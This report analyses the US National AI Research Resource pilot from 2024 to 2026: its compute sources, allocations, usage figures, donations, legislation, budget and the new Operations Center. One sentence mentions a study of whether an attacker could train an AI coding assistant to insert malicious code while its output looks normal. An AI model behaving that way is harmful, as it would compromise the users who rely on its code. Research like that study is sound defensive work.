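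By 2026, having a trillion parameters no longer set a model apart as one of the most advanced. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that anyone could download. It uses about 32 billion parameters at a time, and training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which Horizon could do in about 12 days under the same assumptions. Horizon therefore passes the Task Force's test, at least for models of this kind. It is still far smaller than the leading companies' systems. By late 2025, Amazon had nearly 500,000 of its own AI chips running in one project for Anthropic, more than 100 times the number of GPUs in Horizon.

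The same progress has greatly helped small projects. The NAIRR Task Force cited an estimate that training a model with 1.5 billion parameters cost from $80,000, for a single run, to $1.6 million. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model of about that size in a day on eight rented GPUs. The run cost $672, well within the Task Force's $1,000 startup award.

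## How the plan was carried out, from the 2024 pilot to the 2026 operations center

The Task Force had also proposed the option of a small pilot before the full NAIRR was ready. The federal office overseeing the NAIRR would pay the operators of existing systems to take on AI researchers and invite applications from across the field. Temporary managers would run the pilot, then wind it down once the full NAIRR was working in the second year.

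NSF and its partners launched a pilot in January 2024. But the full NAIRR that was meant to replace it was never established, and NSF is now turning the pilot into the lasting service.

### A quick start on existing machines

An interagency group led by NSF and the White House took up the plan in March 2023, according to NSF's *NAIRR Pilot Update* (2024). That October, President Biden ordered NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days, and it opened on January 24, 2024, four days before the deadline. In May, the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* announced the first projects to receive computing time. Eight received time on DOE systems and the other 27 on NSF-funded machines.

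The pilot gave researchers access to computers about five months before the full NAIRR was due to open, although the government had waited most of a year to order the pilot. Providing access to new machines takes much longer. NSF approved construction funding for Horizon in July 2024, and the first users got access more than two years later.

The pilot drew on most of the kinds of system that the Task Force had wanted to link:

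| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| NSF-funded university systems | Delta and DeltaAI in Illinois; Bridges-2 and Neocortex in Pittsburgh; Expanse and Voyager in San Diego; Frontera and Lonestar6 at TACC |
| DOE laboratories | Summit at Oak Ridge, until it closed; the AI Testbed at Argonne |
| Commercial clouds | Amazon and Microsoft credits, managed through CloudBank |
| Other company contributions | NVIDIA and Voltage Park computing; AI models, data and software from other firms |

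Reuse worked especially well for the unusual hardware the Task Force wanted, because the agencies had already bought several such systems as experiments. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) list two Cerebras machines at Pittsburgh, 42 servers with eight Intel Gaudi chips each at San Diego, and four designs at Argonne, including one from Cerebras.

Oak Ridge kept Summit running through most of 2024, after Frontier had taken over its main work, which made it easier to spare computing time for the pilot. But Summit closed that November, six months after the first awards, so any pilot project still using it had to finish or move to another machine.

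### How researchers applied

NSF leads the pilot, but teams with separate grants do most of the daily work, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance*. For example, one team runs the website and another handles requests for computing time.

The Task Force had asked the future Operating Entity to consider adopting ACCESS's tools. The pilot began using some of them before there was an Operating Entity. It takes applications through XRAS, software first developed for XSEDE and now maintained by ACCESS. David Hart, who works on the pilot's allocations, also helps lead ACCESS's allocation software team, according to ACCESS's *Software Infrastructure*. The pilot and ACCESS also share a help desk, since ACCESS's ticket system has a form for NAIRR support requests.

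For a full-scale request, a researcher writes a three-page proposal justifying the amount of computing. The researcher can name a machine or let the pilot choose one. If reviewers approve the project but the chosen machine is too full, the pilot moves the project to another one if it can, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The award does not cover salaries or other research costs. Teachers apply for computing for their classes through a separate track.

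Reviews usually take less than a month, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC). That is faster than the quarterly panels the Task Force planned, and the proposal is shorter than the longest ACCESS proposals. Moving projects between machines makes good use of scarce computing time, but it can leave a team with hardware its programs weren't written for.

The pilot has also added resources as AI research has changed. By January 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed tokens, the unit in which companies sell use of their AI models. A team that wants to study how a large model behaves may need tokens more than its own GPUs.

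### Requests and supply

NSF has published these totals at different times:

| Date | Served since the launch |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 projects |
| April 2025 | 350 projects |
| Summer 2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators |
| Early 2026 | Over 600 research teams and 6,000 students |
| September 2026 | Over 800 projects |

The categories vary a little, but the growth is clear. The September total comes from NSF's announcement of the Operations Center. The early 2026 figures come from NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, which reported users in all 50 states.

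These numbers are far below the Task Force's targets. It wanted the first round of funding alone to serve 50,000 people with 1,000 hours each. The advanced computing projects on which it based its budget averaged about eight users each. At that rate, the pilot's 800 projects would have about 6,600 researchers, and the 6,000 students bring the total to nearly 13,000. The pilot has probably reached about a quarter of the target number of people in more than two and a half years, and many of them must have received much less computing than the Task Force planned.

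Demand for the NAIRR Pilot's resources exceeded supply from the beginning. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that the first open call drew over 150 requests. The first round of awards supported 35 projects. By April 2025, the pilot had received over 600 requests and approved 350, under 60 percent. The approval rate is only a rough measure of the shortage, because some of the other requests were probably weak or still under review, and an approved project may get fewer hours than it asked for.

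According to the same slides, 80 percent of partner resources were in use, so a fifth of what partners had offered was idle while many applicants were still without an award. One likely reason is that contributions are not interchangeable; for example, a team that needs 100,000 GPU-hours can't do much with a software license.

### What the companies gave

At the launch, NVIDIA promised $30 million in computing and software over two years, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Together these come to $25 million a year, compared with the $375 million a year that the Task Force wanted for resource providers. The companies valued their contributions themselves, and a large customer might pay much less for the same computing.

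A gift measured in hours is easier to judge. Voltage Park, a cloud company, put its contribution at one million hours on NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). An H100 has about eight times the peak speed of the V100, the GPU that the Task Force seems to have had in mind. The donation therefore works out as follows:

- one million H100 hours equal about eight million V100 hours;
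- with four GPUs in each server, that is about two million of the Task Force's node-hours;
- the initial target was 48 to 60 million node-hours, so the gift covers 3 or 4 percent of it.

That is more than all the GPUs of Frontera and Longhorn could have supplied in a year, but meeting even the initial target would take around 25 such gifts every year.

The public and donated shares of the pilot's computing are harder to determine. NSF's headline figures include the number of projects and partners (28 private contributors in early 2026, alongside 13 other federal agencies) but not the computing hours from each source.

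Donations somewhat worsen the dependence on companies that AI Now and Data & Society had warned about, because a donor can decide not to renew, while a government that rents a cloud has a contract. Students who learn on one company's tools may also keep buying them later. NSF argues that the partnership fills a gap that neither business nor government can fill alone, by supporting risky research long before it is commercially viable. That is a good reason to involve public money, but it doesn't address the dependence. A better answer is that the pilot has many donors as well as public machines, so losing one company would not end it.

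### What users found difficult

Government Technology, a news site, described one group accepted into the pilot that had been training models for epilepsy diagnosis on a few local GPUs. Its NAIRR allocation cut training time from a few weeks to a few days, and the group finished its paper. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot to study whether an attacker could train an AI coding assistant to insert malicious code while its output looked normal.

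Others had trouble getting started. The pilot's user experience group surveyed researchers, teachers and students, and EDUCAUSE's *At the Intersection of AI and High-Performance Computing* summarizes the results. Many needed more guidance, did not know what was available or struggled with the initial setup. Some preferred to develop their programs on their own computers before moving to a larger machine. The summary gives no percentages, so it is unclear how common each problem was. Such problems are to be expected when newcomers face a dozen different systems, and a single website did not remove them.

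In June 2025, NSF responded in part by giving PSC extra money to support pilot projects on Bridges-2 more closely, starting with 30. This support resembles the individual help that XSEDE's specialists used to give. It probably works well for those teams, but it would be expensive to offer to all 800.

The Task Force had also wanted an independent evaluator to compare results with what would have happened without the NAIRR. NSF's published results are mostly totals and selected examples. They show that people used the pilot and that some did good work with it, but not how many of the projects would have found computing elsewhere.

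### What happened to the bill and the budget

In July 2023, members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish the NAIRR in law. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025. Supporters reintroduced it in the House that March. When NSF invited proposals for an operations center in September 2025, it cited the White House's AI Action Plan as the basis, not a NAIRR law.

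A law would have made the NAIRR more secure, but Congress would still have had to fund it separately. In its 2024 *NAIRR Pilot IIS Office Hours*, NSF warned researchers that the $2.6 billion was only the Task Force's estimate and that Congress had appropriated nothing for the NAIRR. The White House requested $30 million for the pilot's second year, about 7 percent of what the full plan would have cost annually.

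The agencies do not appear to have held any of the planned $750 million funding rounds for new systems. NSF could hardly have paid for them alone, since its office for research computing spent $249 million in fiscal year 2025, according to slides from NSF (2026), and the Task Force's plan would have cost about $440 million a year. NSF did buy Horizon, but with money from a separate account for major facilities, and the machine serves all fields of science.

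The government carried out the cheaper part of the plan. It linked its existing resources and accepted donations, but it has not added the dedicated new capacity that accounted for most of the budget. The pilot option called for extra money to cover the added use of existing systems. Where NSF did not supply it, pilot projects used capacity that could have gone to other researchers.

### The Operations Center

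The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). On September 1, 2026, NSF announced the NAIRR Operations Center, which is to make the service permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), part of UC San Diego, will lead the center in collaboration with TACC. The award is $35 million over five years, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

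The center is the closest equivalent to the Task Force's Operating Entity, but it is smaller and has less power. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), set out the center's duties.

| | Planned Operating Entity | NAIRR Operations Center |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $60 million a year | About $7 million a year |
| Start | January 2024, on the Task Force's timetable | September 2026 |
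| Portal | Builds and runs it | Builds and runs it |
| Requests for computing time | Runs the review panels | Pilot teams continue at first; center must plan the next step |
| New machines | Helps write funding competitions and recommends which systems to add or retire | Reports what users need; cannot run funding competitions |
| Federal oversight | Office at NSF; committee of agencies sets strategy and chooses providers | Office at NSF; agencies on a steering committee give input |

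The Operations Center's budget is smaller partly because its scope is narrower. The Operating Entity's $60 million a year included $15 million for training and user support and $15 million for developing technology. The Operations Center will provide some training and support, but separately funded teams now do much of that work, and NSF will not pay the center to carry out research projects. Even without those two items, the plan allowed $30 million a year for the portal, data and governance, more than four times the center's whole budget. The portal and the linking of resources alone would have cost $10 million a year.

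Yet the Operating Entity would also have had much more to coordinate. The Task Force set the entity's budget with the same 20 percent rule it used for the machines' running costs. By that rule, $7 million would be enough to support about $35 million of equipment. That is reasonable for connecting systems that other people already run, and NSF did ask for a "lean" organization, but it would be far too small for the NAIRR that the Task Force described.

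The new portal will use TACC's Core Portal and Tapis, software that lets people run jobs and manage data on remote machines through a website. Maytal Dahan, a TACC leader responsible for these interfaces, had already worked on the pilot's portal. The project is again reusing existing software and staff, which should make the change easier for users.

The center has to replace the pilot's website within 12 months of the award, or by about September 2027. By then it must also propose how to handle allocations and user support, and it can keep or replace any of the existing teams. Any transfer should be complete a year later, when NSF will review the center's performance. The Task Force wanted a single organization in place within a year of the launch, but on this schedule it may not be fully working until late 2028.

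### How independent is the center?

A center at UC San Diego fits the Task Force's plan for an organization outside the government, but NSF will supervise it closely. NSF must approve changes to the pilot's services, and the center's continued funding depends partly on meeting its milestones.

Independence from the resource providers is harder to achieve. SDSC and TACC both operate machines that the NAIRR offers, and the portal has to help users decide which machine suits them. The center has fewer chances to favor its own machines than the Operating Entity would have had, because it cannot award money for new systems. It would gain more chances if it took over allocations, but it would be difficult to find a qualified organization with no stake.

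Both centers also have links to the Task Force. Its members included Dan Stanzione, TACC's director, and Michael Norman, a UC San Diego professor who directed SDSC from 2010 until mid-2021, around the time the Task Force began its work. Norman's successor, Frank Würthwein, briefed the Task Force in August 2021 and now directs the Operations Center. These links don't show that anyone influenced the award. NSF made the award more than three years after the Task Force finished, through a competition open to universities, nonprofits and companies, and both centers had long experience running national systems.

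### Are agencies pooling their resources?

On August 4, 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program of regional AI hubs, which will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies. The Operations Center will coordinate with the hubs, so they could add computing to the NAIRR as well as training. But the program seeks partners outside the federal government, while the Task Force had in mind a joint fund of federal agencies. The program's total budget is also less than a seventh of one planned funding round.

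The agencies are doing more together in the Genesis Mission, an effort to use AI for science that President Trump launched in November 2025. It began at DOE, but by July 2026 more than 15 agencies were contributing, with over $5 billion in commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That total isn't directly comparable with the Task Force's $2.6 billion because it includes research grants as well as data and facilities. Still, the commitments show that agencies can pool resources on a large scale when the White House leads.

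Agencies are pooling their resources around DOE's Genesis platform, while NSF builds the NAIRR portal. In July 2026, NSF announced $83 million in awards for scientific data systems meant to support both efforts. It is not yet clear whether researchers with NAIRR accounts will be able to use Genesis computing through the same login or will have to apply to DOE separately. Genesis resources also go to scientific challenges that the government has chosen, so a team with a good idea outside those areas may still have to rely on NAIRR, the smaller system.
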